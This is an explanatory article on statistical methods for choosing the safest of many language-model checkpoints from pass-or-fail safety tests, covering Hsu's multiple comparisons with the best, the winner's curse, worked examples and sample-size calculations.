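# Choosing the safest of many AI checkpoints: multiple comparisons with the best and sample sizes for pass-or-fail safety tests

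## Why the checkpoint with the fewest failures may not be the safest

The developer of a language model saves copies of it at intervals during and after training, and each copy is called a *checkpoint*. Checkpoints from one training run can behave quite differently, and usually only one is released to users. A developer who puts safety first will want to release the checkpoint that misbehaves least often. To find it, the developer runs a pass-or-fail test on every candidate. The test consists of *items*, each a prompt or a staged scenario, to which a checkpoint either responds acceptably or does not.

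A checkpoint's *failure rate* is the probability that it fails an item drawn at random from the population the test represents. The safest checkpoint is the one with the lowest failure rate, but the developer sees only how many times each checkpoint fails on a limited number of items. The checkpoint with the fewest failures may merely have been lucky. The statistician Jason Hsu devised a procedure for such choices, multiple comparisons with the best, which discards a checkpoint only if the data show that it is worse than the best. This caution is justified because luck can have a large effect on the counts.

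### The luck in a test score

Suppose a checkpoint fails 3% of the time. The figure is realistic. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the share of harmless responses to harmful requests for five Claude models without a system prompt, and the shares run from 94.67% to 97.09%, which makes failure rates of 2.9% to 5.3%. On 1,000 random items the checkpoint will fail 30 on average, but on any particular 1,000 it may well fail 24 or 37. This scatter is *binomial noise*, the same thing that makes a fair coin land heads 46 times in 100 tosses. The *standard error* measures its typical size. For a failure rate $p$ and $n$ items it is

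$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

which here comes to 0.54 percentage points. Because of the square root, halving the noise takes four times as many items.

A *confidence interval* uses the standard error to give a range for the true rate. The simplest version is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If the test were repeated many times, about 95% of these intervals would contain the true rate. Thirty failures in 1,000 give an interval from 1.9% to 4.1%.

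To claim that checkpoint A is worse than checkpoint B, the developer needs to test the difference. A *one-sided test* checks only whether A is worse, and calls it worse only if its excess of failures is larger than chance would produce 5% of the time if A were no worse. One such test has a 5% risk of a false alarm. But twenty checkpoints form 190 pairs, and if all twenty are equally safe, testing every pair will produce nine or ten false alarms on average. The chance of at least one false alarm across all the tests is the *family-wise error*, which is the risk to keep at 5% when one decision depends on all of them.

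*Power* is the chance of detecting a real difference. When choosing among many checkpoints, it is the chance of discarding every candidate that is worse than the safest by at least a stated gap. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends setting that gap to the smallest difference that would change the decision. If the number of test items is fixed, a power calculation can instead give the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest gap the test will usually catch. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, suggests calculating this before deciding whether the evaluation is worth running.

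### Twenty equal checkpoints

A developer tests twenty checkpoints, each on its own separate set of 1,000 items, and keeps the one with the lowest observed failure rate. If all twenty truly fail 3% of the time, what will that lowest rate be?

Each observed rate behaves very nearly like a draw from a normal distribution, the bell curve, with a mean of 3% and a standard deviation of 0.54 points. The smallest of 20 independent normal draws lies on average 1.87 standard deviations below the mean, so the winner will show about

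$$3.0\%-1.87\times 0.54\%\approx 2.0\%.$$

That is 20 failures, compared with the 30 expected from the true rate. The unluckiest checkpoint will have about 40. A table of results would show one checkpoint failing twice as often as another, even though their true failure rates are the same.

Choosing the winner does no harm in this example, because all twenty checkpoints are equally safe, but the developer will believe the winner is safer than it is. Its score is a third too low, and the simple 95% interval around that score, 1.1% to 2.9%, misses the true rate of 3%. (A more careful interval formula gives 1.3% to 3.1%, which barely includes it.) Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*: the luck that helped a candidate win also makes its score look better than it should, so a sound estimate needs a correction or fresh items. Using more items reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it.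 With 10,000 per checkpoint, or 200,000 in all, the winner's score would still average 2.7%. Giving every checkpoint the same items usually helps too, because a hard set of items then raises all the failure rates together.

The developer can also choose the wrong checkpoint. If one of the twenty truly fails 2% of the time and the rest fail 3%, it should show about 20 failures, almost exactly as many as the luckiest of the other nineteen. Based on binomial probabilities, the developer will pick the safest checkpoint only about 55% of the time, if ties are broken at random. Otherwise, the developer will ship a worse one with a score that looks excellent.

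### Which, how far, and whether

People draw three different conclusions from a table of failure counts, and each needs different evidence. The first is which checkpoint is safest. If all twenty are equally safe, none is the safest, even though the one with the lowest count appears to be. The second is how far the other checkpoints fall short of the safest. A developer who picks a checkpoint 0.1 points worse than the safest has lost very little, while one who picks a checkpoint 5 points worse has made a bad mistake, though both choices were "wrong". The third is whether any checkpoint is safe enough to release. Comparing checkpoints can't settle this, because even the safest of the twenty may not be safe enough.

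A safety test can be large enough to clear one checkpoint against a 1% limit on its harm rate but far too small to rank it reliably against another. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that 299 prompts without a failure are enough to rule out a harm rate of 1% while keeping the risk of false certification below 5%. Distinguishing a model with a 1% harm rate from one with a 0.5% rate, at 80% power, takes about 3,679 prompts per model.

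### Sample sizes in current safety papers

Most published safety comparisons are much smaller than that. In the doctoral thesis *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) puts the typical sample in current work on language-model safety at 100 to 500 examples. Maloyan attacked models that were judging other models' answers, using 50 prompts for each combination of model, attack and task. When about half the attacks succeed, 50 prompts per group can detect only differences of about 28 percentage points or more with 80% power. Pooling four tasks gives 200 prompts per model and lowers this to about 14 points. Maloyan therefore declines to rank GPT-4 against Claude-3-Opus, whose results under the strongest attack differ by 2.8 points.

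Those thresholds apply to failure rates near 50%, where binomial noise is greatest. Near 3%, the detectable gap is smaller in percentage points but no smaller relative to the failure rate. By the same calculation, a test with 200 items per checkpoint can reliably distinguish a 3% failure rate only from a rate of about 10% or more, which is over three times as high.

Published power figures can also be too optimistic. *Capable but Careless* (2026), a study of whether computer-using agents leak private information, reports that a test comparing two proportions can detect gaps of 17.2 points with 50 cases and 11.7 points with 117. But its stated effect sizes equal $2.8/\sqrt{n}$, the formula for comparing one group with a known, fixed rate. The formula for comparing two groups of $n$ cases each is $2.8\sqrt{2/n}$, which raises the detectable gaps to roughly 23 and 16 points. The 23-point gap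 is much closer to Maloyan's figure for 50 prompts.

Small samples mislead most when there are many comparisons. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) ran seven open-weight models on the same 250 prompts, all designed to elicit harmful content. They tested all 21 pairs of models at the 5% level and found 14 significant differences. They did not correct for multiple comparisons because, they said, the study was exploratory. The crudest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Applying it to tests recomputed from the published rates leaves nine of the 14 differences significant. Six of the nine involve Mistral-7B, whose 62% failure rate was so high that a statistical test was hardly necessary.

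The three models with the fewest failures in that ranking were Llama-3-8B, which failed 43 prompts, Llama-3.1-8B, which failed 46, and Phi-4-14B, which failed 50. None of these differences is distinguishable from noise, with or without correction for multiple comparisons. Which model comes first also depends on how failures are counted. Llama-3-8B comes first when partly harmful answers count as failures. If only fully harmful answers count, Llama-3.1-8B comes first with a single failure, and a cruder judge that searches for refusal phrases puts Phi-4-14B first.

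Some studies use larger samples and correct properly for multiple comparisons. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) searched for hidden biases across 30 to 190 concepts per model, applied Bonferroni's correction, and used between 766 and 2,500 pairs of inputs per concept in its final stage. With 1,000 to 2,000 pairs, it could detect differences as small as about 4 to 5 points. That is good by the field's standards, but such differences are still larger than the entire failure rate of the checkpoints in the example above.

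### How developers choose checkpoints now

*Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) lists three simple, common methods: take the checkpoint with the best reward during training, take the one with the best score on held-out validation data, or keep the last. *PragReST* (2026), which trains models to understand implied meaning, uses the validation method carefully. It saved a checkpoint at every training step, graded all of them on the same held-out rows, and kept the most accurate. With so many candidates, the twenty-checkpoint calculation is quite relevant to the winning validation score, though the paper's reported results come from separate benchmarks. Even safety research does not always select checkpoints by failure rate. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*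 (2026) selected them in its main condition by how closely the model's similarity judgements matched those of humans.

Picking the checkpoint with the best score may bring little improvement, even when the checkpoints' scores differ by several points. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) examined 75 completed fine-tuning runs with 1,038 checkpoints in total. Within a run, the best and worst checkpoints differed in observed accuracy by a median of 3.5 points. For 60 of the runs, all on mathematics, they selected the checkpoint with the best accuracy on roughly 300 validation examples and scored it on separate questions. It scored 0.71 points higher than the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, but only 0.01 points higher than the final checkpoint, with a 95% interval from −0.33 to +0.35. A repeat on commonsense questions,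 with 1,024 validation examples, gave a gain of 0.09 points, and the interval again included zero. These are accuracy scores, and safety failures may well vary more from one checkpoint to the next.

Newer proposals use uncertainty or confidence, though not always the kind at issue here. Nguyen and colleagues use the model's uncertainty about its own answers. Their method looks at the training steps just before each checkpoint, finds the small percentage of questions on which the model was least sure of its answers, and ranks checkpoints by their average reward on those questions. This needs no validation set and almost no extra computing. But the method doesn't estimate how likely the ranking is to be wrong, and the largest reported gains, up to 7.5%, come from evaluations such as AMC 2023, which has only 50 problems, each worth two percentage points.

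Xu, Li and Salas (2026), in *Robust Checkpoint Selection for Multimodal LLMs via Multi-Stage Evaluation and Stability-Aware Ranking*, tackle sampling noise by repeatedly ranking checkpoints on random subsets of 500 to 800 samples out of about 2,400. Ranking by mean score gave a consistency of only 0.38 for first place. When a judge model instead compared several checkpoints' answers side by side, consistency rose to 0.82, and a final round of head-to-head comparisons raised it to 0.89. They also estimate by resampling the probability that one checkpoint beats another, and send doubtful cases to humans. These methods make the ranking more stable but not necessarily correct, since a judge with a steady bias will pick the same wrong checkpoint every time. The resampled probability also covers only one pair at a time, so it doesn't limit the error across all the candidates. *StepCOPS* (2026),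 a proposal for certified selection, at least declares its 24 candidates in advance, combining six models with two system prompts and two ways of sampling answers.

Developers' own documents contain less information about how they choose a release checkpoint. Anthropic states that it takes snapshots at various points in training and that, unless otherwise specified, the evaluations in its system card come from the final snapshots. This statement identifies which snapshots Anthropic tested but doesn't give a rule for choosing which one to release.

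*Agaram 2.5B* (2026), the report on a Tamil-first language model, describes a selection rule that its developers fixed in advance. To be eligible, a checkpoint had to stay close to an earlier version on translation, do no worse than it on tool use, and pass every probe about the model's identity and about users in crisis. The rule would then select the earliest eligible checkpoint within 2 points of the best chat score among them. No checkpoint was eligible. Those from step 700 to step 1,029 failed only one item, an identity probe on which they accepted a user's false claim that the model had earlier called itself Gemma, the name of a Google model. The developers waived that item and made step 700 the finalist. A manual review found that some faults had been repaired and new ones introduced, and the first author then chose the release checkpoint. The developers caution that these selection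 results are not independent tests, and they still list the waived item as a failure of the released model.

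## How multiple comparisons with the best works

Hsu developed multiple comparisons with the best (MCB) in the early 1980s. It limits the risk of discarding the safest checkpoint to a stated level. The method needs only each candidate's average score, a measure of the noise in those scores, and a critical value from a table or a computer. The textbook version assumes that the scores are roughly normal with the same spread for every candidate, and that each candidate has a separate set of $n$ observations. Failure rates meet these assumptions only approximately. The method needs changes to handle rare failures, shared test items and resemblance between checkpoints, but the logic is easiest to see in the textbook version.

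### The quantity to estimate

Hsu (1981), in *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for all Distances from the "Best"*, put upper limits on how far each candidate falls short of the best one. For checkpoints, that distance is a checkpoint's failure rate minus the lowest failure rate in the group. It can't be negative, and it is zero for the safest checkpoint no matter how far that checkpoint leads.

Hsu (1984), in *Constrained Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Multiple Comparisons with the Best*, instead compared each candidate with the best of the *others*. If $\mu_i$ is the true mean of candidate $i$ and a high mean is good, the target is

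$$\mu_i-\max_{j\neq i}\mu_j,$$

where the second term is the highest mean among all the candidates except $i$. With failure rates a low number is good, so the maximum becomes a minimum:

$$p_i-\min_{j\neq i}p_j.$$

If three checkpoints have true failure rates of 2%, 3% and 5%, their values are −1, +1 and +3 percentage points. Only the safest checkpoint can have a negative value, and the size of that value is its lead over the runner-up. Every other checkpoint's value is still its distance from the safest, so the new target keeps all the information in the old one. Finner, Tang and colleagues (2020) give two reasons for switching targets in *Partitioning for Confidence Sets, Confident Directions, and Decision Paths*, a handbook chapter that Hsu co-wrote. Zero becomes the natural reference point, and the two ends of each interval match two older methods of selection.

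### From Dunnett's test to a retained set

MCB is built from a test that Charles Dunnett published in 1955. *Dunnett's test* compares several treatments with one *control*, such as a placebo, while holding the family-wise error at a chosen level. All the comparisons share the control group, so if that group does badly by chance, every treatment will look good. Dunnett's critical value takes this into account, so it is a little smaller than Bonferroni's. An Alzheimer's trial that Finner and colleagues use as an example compared four treatments with the same placebo. The middle dose of the new drug beat the placebo by an estimated 3.71 points, but it only just passed the test because its lower confidence limit was 0.006, barely above zero.

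In a placebo trial, the experimenters choose the control in advance. With checkpoints, the natural control would be the safest one, but nobody knows which one that is. Hsu's method therefore treats each candidate in turn as the control.

Suppose five checkpoints, A to E, fail 22, 31, 38, 45 and 64 times, each on its own set of $n = 1{,}000$ items. The developer first estimates the standard error of the difference between two checkpoints' failure rates. One pass-or-fail outcome has a variance of $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the checkpoint's failure rate. Averaging this over the five checkpoints and taking the square root gives a pooled standard deviation, $\hat\sigma$, of 0.195. The standard error is then $\hat\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$, or 0.87 percentage points.

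The next ingredient is the critical value $d$. A single one-sided comparison at the 5% level would use 1.64. Four comparisons against one control need 2.16. Multiplying by the standard error gives the margin that luck can plausibly explain:

$$w=d\,\hat\sigma\sqrt{2/n},$$

which here is 1.9 points.

Next, checkpoint C is the control. If C is truly the safest, no rival should beat it by more than the margin of 1.9 points. The developer needs to check only A, the rival with the fewest failures, because if A doesn't beat C by more than the margin, no other rival will. A's failure rate of 2.2% is 1.6 points below C's 3.8%, so C could still be the safest. When D is the control, A beats it by 2.3 points, more than the margin, so the developer discards D.

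To get an interval for each checkpoint, the developer subtracts the lowest rate among the others, then adds and subtracts the margin. If the resulting interval lies entirely on one side of zero, the end nearer zero moves to zero. Written out, the interval for $p_i-\min_{j\neq i}p_j$ is

$$\Big[\min\big(0,\ \hat p_i-\min_{j\neq i}\hat p_j-w\big),\ \ \max\big(0,\ \hat p_i-\min_{j\neq i}\hat p_j+w\big)\Big].$$

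A hat marks an observed rate rather than a true one. The outer minimum and maximum cut the interval off at zero. Such intervals are called *constrained* because they always include zero, if only as an endpoint. Goldsman and Nelson (1998) give the formula for both directions in *Statistical Screening, Selection, and Multiple Comparison Procedures in Computer Simulation*. When high scores are good, the only change is that $\max_{j\neq i}$ replaces $\min_{j\neq i}$.

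| Checkpoint | Failure rate | Minus lowest other rate | Interval before cutting | MCB interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.2% | −0.9 | −2.8 to 1.0 | −2.8 to 1.0 | Retained |
| B | 3.1% | 0.9 | −1.0 to 2.8 | −1.0 to 2.8 | Retained |
| C | 3.8% | 1.6 | −0.3 to 3.5 | −0.3 to 3.5 | Retained |
| D | 4.5% | 2.3 | 0.4 to 4.2 | 0 to 4.2 | Discarded |
| E | 6.4% | 4.2 | 2.3 to 6.1 | 0 to 6.1 | Discarded |

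The *retained set* consists of the checkpoints whose intervals extend below zero, here A, B and C. If only one checkpoint remained, the upper end of its interval would be zero, and the developer could declare it the safest. When several remain, being in the set means only that the data haven't ruled out a checkpoint as the safest. C, for example, may be as much as 3.5 points worse than the safest.

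With twenty checkpoints, $d$ rises to 2.63. In the earlier example of twenty equally safe checkpoints, this makes the margin about 2.0 points, roughly the gap between the luckiest and unluckiest checkpoints. A developer who would have picked the winner at 2.0% now keeps nearly all twenty, which is inconvenient but correct, because they are equally safe.

### Why the error level holds

A developer can test twenty checkpoints, each at the 5% level, and still have only a 5% risk of discarding the safest. Each test's hypothesis is that its checkpoint is the safest, and only one of the twenty hypotheses can be true (leaving ties aside for now). If checkpoint 7 is the safest, then "checkpoint 12 is the safest" is false, and rejecting it is not an error. The developer can make an error only by rejecting the hypothesis for checkpoint 7, and the risk of that is 5%.

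The correction for comparing many candidates is made inside each test. *Where Does the Union Bound Go?* (de Heide, 2026) explains this in detail for best-arm identification, a close relative of MCB in machine learning in which an algorithm samples several options until it can name the best. The statement "this one is best" combines $K-1$ claims, one for each rival, and a false alarm about any of them is enough to discard the true best, so each test must correct for $K-1$ comparisons. With twenty checkpoints, that means 19 one-sided comparisons, whereas comparing every pair in both directions would mean 380.

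The proof needs only one probability statement. Let $b$ be the truly safest checkpoint. Nobody knows its identity, but Dunnett's guarantee applies to it as it would to any other control. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the chosen error level,

$$(\hat p_b-\hat p_j)-(p_b-p_j)\le w\quad\text{for every } j\neq b.$$

In words, luck doesn't make $b$ look worse against any rival by more than the margin. Whenever these $k-1$ inequalities hold, for $k$ candidates, everything else follows by arithmetic:

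- **The safest checkpoint stays in.** Its true rate is no higher than any rival's, so $p_b-p_j$ is zero or negative. The inequality then gives $\hat p_b\le\hat p_j+w$ for every rival, and $b$ survives.
- **The upper end is right for every other checkpoint $i$.** Setting $j=i$ and rearranging gives $p_i-p_b\le\hat p_i-\hat p_b+w$. The formula subtracts the lowest observed rate among the others instead of $\hat p_b$, which can only make the limit higher.
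- **The lower end is right for $b$.** Call the rival with the lowest observed rate $m$. The lead of $b$ over its true runner-up is no bigger than its lead over $m$, so $p_b-\min_{j\neq b}p_j\ge p_b-p_m$. By the inequality, this is at least $\hat p_b-\hat p_m-w$.
- **The remaining ends are right automatically.** The true value for $b$ is zero or negative, and no upper end is ever below zero. The true value for every other checkpoint is zero or positive, and no lower end is ever above zero.

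The last item is the reason for cutting at zero. Cutting makes half of the limits true by construction, so the developer can use the whole error allowance for the other half, and all the intervals contain their true values simultaneously with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

The argument doesn't depend much on the exact formula for the margin. Gonzalez-Hodar, Milz and Song (2025), in *Nonparametric Robust Comparison of Solutions under Input Uncertainty*, credit the same step to a 1992 paper by Chang and Hsu and state it more generally. Any limits work if, for each candidate, the limits on its differences from all its rivals hold simultaneously with the required probability. Later methods can therefore replace Dunnett's margin with one suited to correlated candidates.

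Ties are harmless. If all twenty checkpoints are equally safe, each has a 5% chance of being discarded, so the developer will discard one on average. But the interval for a discarded checkpoint means only that it is no safer than the best of the others, which is true, and nineteen equally safe ones usually remain.

The risk of losing the safest checkpoint also reaches 5% only when every rival is practically as safe, and then losing the safest one does little harm. If the safest checkpoint fails 2% of the time and the other nineteen fail 3%, the risk is far below 5%. The main problem in that case is that the margin is twice the one-point gap in failure rates, so 1,000 items will eliminate only a few of the nineteen.

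### The water filters

SAS's *Multiple Comparisons with the Best* (1996), the documentation for a set of statistical programs, works through data that Hsu used in 1984 from an experiment comparing seven brands of water filter. The experimenters ran water through each filter, incubated the filter and counted the bacterial colonies that grew on it. A better filter catches more bacteria, so the highest mean count is best. Five brands had data for three filters each, but brands 4 and 7 had data for only two because some were missing.

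| Brand | Colonies on each filter | Mean | 95% MCB interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69, 122, 95 | 95.3 | −153.9 to 0 | Discarded |
| 2 | 118, 154, 102 | 124.7 | −124.6 to 0 | Discarded |
| 3 | 171, 132, 182 | 161.7 | −87.6 to 0 | Discarded |
| 4 | 122, 119 | 120.5 | −133.8 to 0 | Discarded |
| 5 | 204, 225, 190 | 206.3 | −7.95 to 86.84 | Retained |
| 6 | 140, 130, 127 | 132.3 | −116.9 to 0 | Discarded |
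| 7 | 170, 165 | 167.5 | −86.84 to 7.95 | Retained |

The pooled standard deviation, $\hat\sigma$, is 20.3 colonies. The brands have different numbers of filters, so the margin depends on which two are compared. With brand $i$ as the control, the margin between brands $i$ and $j$ is $d_i\,\hat\sigma\sqrt{1/n_i+1/n_j}$, where $n_i$ and $n_j$ are the numbers of filters and $d_i$ is the critical value for control $i$. Calculated back from the published intervals, $d_i$ is about 2.59 for a control with three filters and 2.53 for a control with two.

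Brand 5 has the highest mean, so every other brand is compared with it. Brand 3's mean is 44.7 colonies lower, and the margin for that comparison is 42.9. Adding the margin to the difference gives −1.7, which the cut raises to an upper end of zero, so brand 3 is excluded. It is excluded only narrowly, with a p-value of 0.042. (The p-value is the smallest error level at which the data would exclude the brand.) Brand 7's mean is 38.8 colonies lower than brand 5's, but the margin is 46.8, so its upper end is 7.95 and it stays in.

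Brands 7 and 3 fell on opposite sides of the cutoff, but their means differ by only six colonies, and MCB never tests them against each other. The result therefore doesn't show that brand 7 is better than brand 3.

Brand 5's observed lead over its strongest competitor, brand 7, is 38.8. Subtracting the margin of 46.8 gives the lower end of brand 5's interval, −7.95. Since this is below zero, the data don't establish that brand 5 is the best, even though it caught 23% more bacteria than the runner-up. At 95% confidence, we can conclude only that the best brand is either 5 or 7. An experimenter willing to accept an error level of just over 10% could have declared brand 5 the best.

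### Two older goals in one interval

Before Hsu, statisticians who wanted to pick the best of several candidates had two main approaches. Shanti Gupta's *subset selection*, from 1956, returns a group of candidates that contains the best one with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Robert Bechhofer's *indifference-zone selection*, from 1954, returns a single candidate. The user first names a difference $\delta$ too small to care about. If the true best leads by more than $\delta$, the procedure picks it with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

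Hsu's 1984 paper shows that MCB intervals contain both. When high scores are good, Gupta's subset consists of exactly the candidates whose intervals have positive upper ends. In the filter data these are brands 5 and 7. An upper end of zero means that a candidate is not the best. The documentation for the statistics program JMP, *With Best, Hsu MCB* (2021), notes the same equivalence between the intervals and Gupta's subset.

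The size of Gupta's subset depends on the data, and with noisy data the subset may include almost every checkpoint. Goldsman and Nelson mention *restricted* versions, which let the experimenter cap the size in advance. This may be useful to a developer who can retest only four checkpoints.

The lower ends of the intervals give Bechhofer's result. The candidate with the highest observed mean has an observed lead of at least zero, so the lower end of its interval is no lower than $-w$. If $n$ is large enough that $w\le\delta$, this candidate is within $\delta$ of the true best with probability at least $1-\alpha$. If the true best also leads all its rivals by more than $\delta$, no other candidate is that close to it, so the candidate with the highest observed mean is the true best with at least the same probability.

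With failure rates, the roles of the two ends are reversed. The lower ends determine which checkpoints stay in the set, and the upper end for the checkpoint with the fewest failures limits how much worse than the safest it can be. In the five-checkpoint example, the upper end for checkpoint A is 1.0 percentage points. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that A's failure rate is at most one percentage point higher than the safest checkpoint's, but can't say that A is the safest. For a release decision, this limit may well be more useful than knowing which checkpoints remain in the set.

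The statement about A is valid even though we used the data to choose A, because the confidence level applies to all five intervals jointly and so covers whichever checkpoint we choose. A's own score of 2.2% is still subject to the winner's curse, because the interval bounds only the difference between A and its safest rival.

Finner and colleagues stress that the user can draw both inferences with a combined 5% risk of error. For the filters, an experimenter can say that the best brand is 5 or 7 and that brand 5 is at most eight colonies short of the best. Anyone who considers eight colonies trivial can buy brand 5.

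Unlike MCB, Bechhofer's approach requires the experimenter to know $\sigma$ before testing in order to choose $n$. If $\sigma$ has to be estimated from the data, the margin may turn out larger than planned. A single round of testing can then make a small enough margin likely but not certain, and sample-size rules give the $n$ needed to do that.

### What constrained intervals give up

The usual alternative is Tukey's method, which forms an interval for the difference between every pair of candidates. *Simultaneous confidence sets for ranks using the partitioning principle* (2017) notes that, with equal sample sizes, these intervals are the shortest possible among methods that give all pairs equally wide intervals at the same overall confidence. But a developer looking for the safest checkpoint has little need to compare the two worst ones precisely.

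Covering all the pairs makes the margins wider. With twenty checkpoints and plenty of data, Tukey's critical value is 3.54, while Dunnett's is 2.63. On 1,000 items with failure rates near 3%, that raises the margin from 2.0 points to 2.7, and getting it back down would take about 80% more items. In the filter data, Tukey's margin between two brands with three filters each is about 58 colonies, so brand 3, which trails by 44.7, could no longer be ruled out, leaving three possible winners instead of two.

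However, Tukey's method gives a minimum for how much worse a discarded candidate is, and constrained MCB doesn't. Brand 1 trails brand 5 by 111 colonies. Its MCB interval runs from −153.9 to 0, so its true shortfall could be anything from almost nothing to 154 colonies. By Tukey's method, the shortfall is at least 53. The documentation for another statistics program, Minitab's *What is Hsu's MCB?*, notes that MCB gives no minimum for how much better or worse a candidate is. This is because constrained MCB cuts the interval off at zero, which removes the end that would have given the minimum.

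*A method of unconstrained multiple comparisons with the best* (Hsu, 1985) introduced a version without the cut. SAS's programs compute it from two-sided Dunnett tests or from Tukey's intervals. This version needs a larger critical value, because limits that were true by construction must now be supported by the data. That makes it harder to discard a candidate, but the experimenter learns more about the ones it rules out.

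The constrained version usually works well for choosing a checkpoint because it gives up detail at the lower end of the interval but keeps the upper end, which matters more. A developer about to delete checkpoint E doesn't need to know whether it is at least two or at least three points worse than the safest. Goldsman and Nelson observe that cost or ease of installation may tempt a buyer to choose an inferior system if it isn't inferior by much. A developer may be similarly tempted by a discarded checkpoint that is much better at programming. Checkpoint D's interval, 0 to 4.2, indicates that choosing it would lead to at most 4.2 more failures per hundred items than choosing the safest.

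The unconstrained version, or Tukey's method, is worth using despite its larger margin of error when a developer needs to show how large a deficit is. For example, an interval that starts at zero can't show that a particular stage of training raised the failure rate by at least two points.

### A different test with the same name

Forecasting researchers use a different test from Hsu's that is also called "multiple comparisons with the best". It goes back to a 2005 paper by Koning, Franses and colleagues. *The M3 Competition* compared each method in a well-known forecasting contest with the best method and with the average one. For each dataset, the researcher ranks the methods from first to last, then averages each method's ranks over the datasets and calls a method inferior if its average rank is too far from the best average rank.

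*Deep Generative Spatiotemporal Engression for Probabilistic Forecasting of Epidemics* (2026) applies the rank test to results on six datasets. The best model had an average rank of 2.18 on one accuracy measure. The paper takes its threshold from Nemenyi's test, which compares every pair of methods. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) describes the forecasters' MCB as practically equivalent to Nemenyi's test, but *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) distinguishes the two because Koning and colleagues compared methods with the best rather than comparing every pair. In that study, the two leading methods had average ranks of 1.786 and 1.893, a difference of 0.107, which would have had to reach 0.886 to be statistically significant.

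The distinction matters because ranks do not reflect the size of a difference. Suppose a developer tests two checkpoints on ten categories of harm, with the same number of items in each. The first checkpoint fails one item fewer than the second in each of nine categories and fifty more in the tenth. It has the better average rank even though it fails 41 more items in total. A developer who finds "MCB" in a software package should check whether the output is in percentage points or ranks before using it to choose a checkpoint by failure rate.

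## Choosing the sample size for a target power

MCB has at most a 5% risk of discarding the safest checkpoint, however small the test, but a small test also leaves bad checkpoints in the retained set. Before testing, the developer therefore needs to work out how many items will be enough to remove the clearly worse checkpoints.

Suppose the safest of twenty checkpoints fails 2% of the time and the other nineteen fail 4%. Each checkpoint gets its own set of $n$ random items, and the error level $\alpha$ is 5%. The smallest gap that matters to the developer, $\delta$, is two percentage points. The developer wants the smallest $n$ that gives an 80% chance of discarding all nineteen.

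### The power of an equality test

The usual sample-size calculation for several groups starts from a test of the hypothesis that all the groups are the same, such as the F-test for averages or the chi-squared test for proportions. For the twenty checkpoints, 80% power requires about 2,000 items per checkpoint.

That is far too few for the developer's purpose. Rejecting equality shows that the twenty failure rates are not all the same, but it doesn't show which checkpoints to discard. With 2,000 items each, MCB has only about a 30% chance of discarding all nineteen worse checkpoints. An equality test can also reject because of one bad checkpoint that nobody would have chosen. If one checkpoint fails 8% of the time and the other nineteen all fail 3%, a test with 1,000 items each will almost certainly reject equality, even though the nineteen better checkpoints are equally safe.

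Ohio State University's *Sample size computation for multiple comparisons*, a page about Hsu's approach, raises a further objection that the power of an equality test includes the chance of a wrong conclusion. The F-test may reject equality because treatment 2 has a much higher sample average than treatment 3, even though its true average is lower. A calculation that counts this as a success will recommend too small an experiment.

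### Correct and useful inference

Hsu developed a better target in *Sample size computation for designing multiple comparison experiments* (1988) and later in an appendix to the textbook *Multiple Comparisons* (1996). An inference is *correct* if every separation between treatments is in the right direction, and *useful* if it separates all the treatments that are sufficiently far apart. The experimenter chooses the sample size that gives the desired probability of an inference that is both correct and useful.

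With MCB, if the margin $w$ is less than half of $\delta$, the developer has at least a 95% chance of discarding every checkpoint whose true failure rate is at least $\delta$ higher than the safest one's. This is because, at least 95% of the time, chance shrinks the safest checkpoint's observed lead over each rival by no more than $w$. A rival that is truly $\delta$ worse then has an observed failure rate at least $\delta-w$ higher. That difference is more than $w$, which is the threshold for discarding a checkpoint. In the five-checkpoint example the margin was 1.9 points, so this guarantee covered only checkpoints more than 3.8 points worse than the safest.

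The joint probability is awkward to calculate because both parts depend on the same estimate of the noise. If the experimenter overestimates the noise, the margins are too wide, which makes both wrong and useful separations rarer. Olivier Guilbaud, a statistician at the drug company Astra, proposed two shortcuts in 1997. One subtracts both failure probabilities from 1, as if the two failures never happened together, and gives an answer that is slightly too low. The other multiplies the two success probabilities, as if they were independent, and gives an answer that is slightly too high, because an error in the noise estimate raises one probability and lowers the other.

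If an inference has a 95% chance of being correct and an 85% chance of being useful, the shortcuts give 80% and 80.75% for the chance of both. The true joint probability lies between them, so there is little need for the exact calculation. Ohio State University's page recommends Guilbaud's technique over the original computation because the technique applies to more general designs. *Sample size determination for multiple comparison studies* (Pan and Kupper, 1999) uses a similar joint requirement for confidence intervals, which must both contain the true values and be narrow enough.

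### A sample-size rule for discarding the worse candidates

*Power Analysis in a SMART Design* (Artman, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2018) extends the method in Hsu's appendix to a kind of medical trial in which the candidates' scores are correlated. In a SMART (sequential, multiple assignment, randomized trial), researchers randomly assign patients to treatments more than once, and later assignments often depend on how the patient responded to the first treatment. The trial compares complete treatment plans, known as *dynamic treatment regimes*. One patient's history can fit several regimes, so that patient can contribute to several scores.

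Their rule gives the number of patients needed to exclude every regime that is worse than the best by at least a chosen amount. The same rule applies to checkpoints, with checkpoints in place of regimes and items in place of patients. The version below reverses the signs because a low failure rate is good.

The main input is the *covariance matrix*, $\Sigma$, a table of how much each candidate's outcomes vary and how much they vary together. From it comes the standard deviation of the difference between candidates $i$ and $j$ on one item:

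$$s_{ij}=\sqrt{\Sigma_{ii}+\Sigma_{jj}-2\Sigma_{ij}}.$$

With $n$ items, the standard error of the difference between the failure rates of checkpoints $i$ and $j$ is $s_{ij}/\sqrt n$. If each checkpoint is tested on its own items, the covariances $\Sigma_{ij}$ are zero, and $\Sigma_{ii}$ is $p_i(1-p_i)$.

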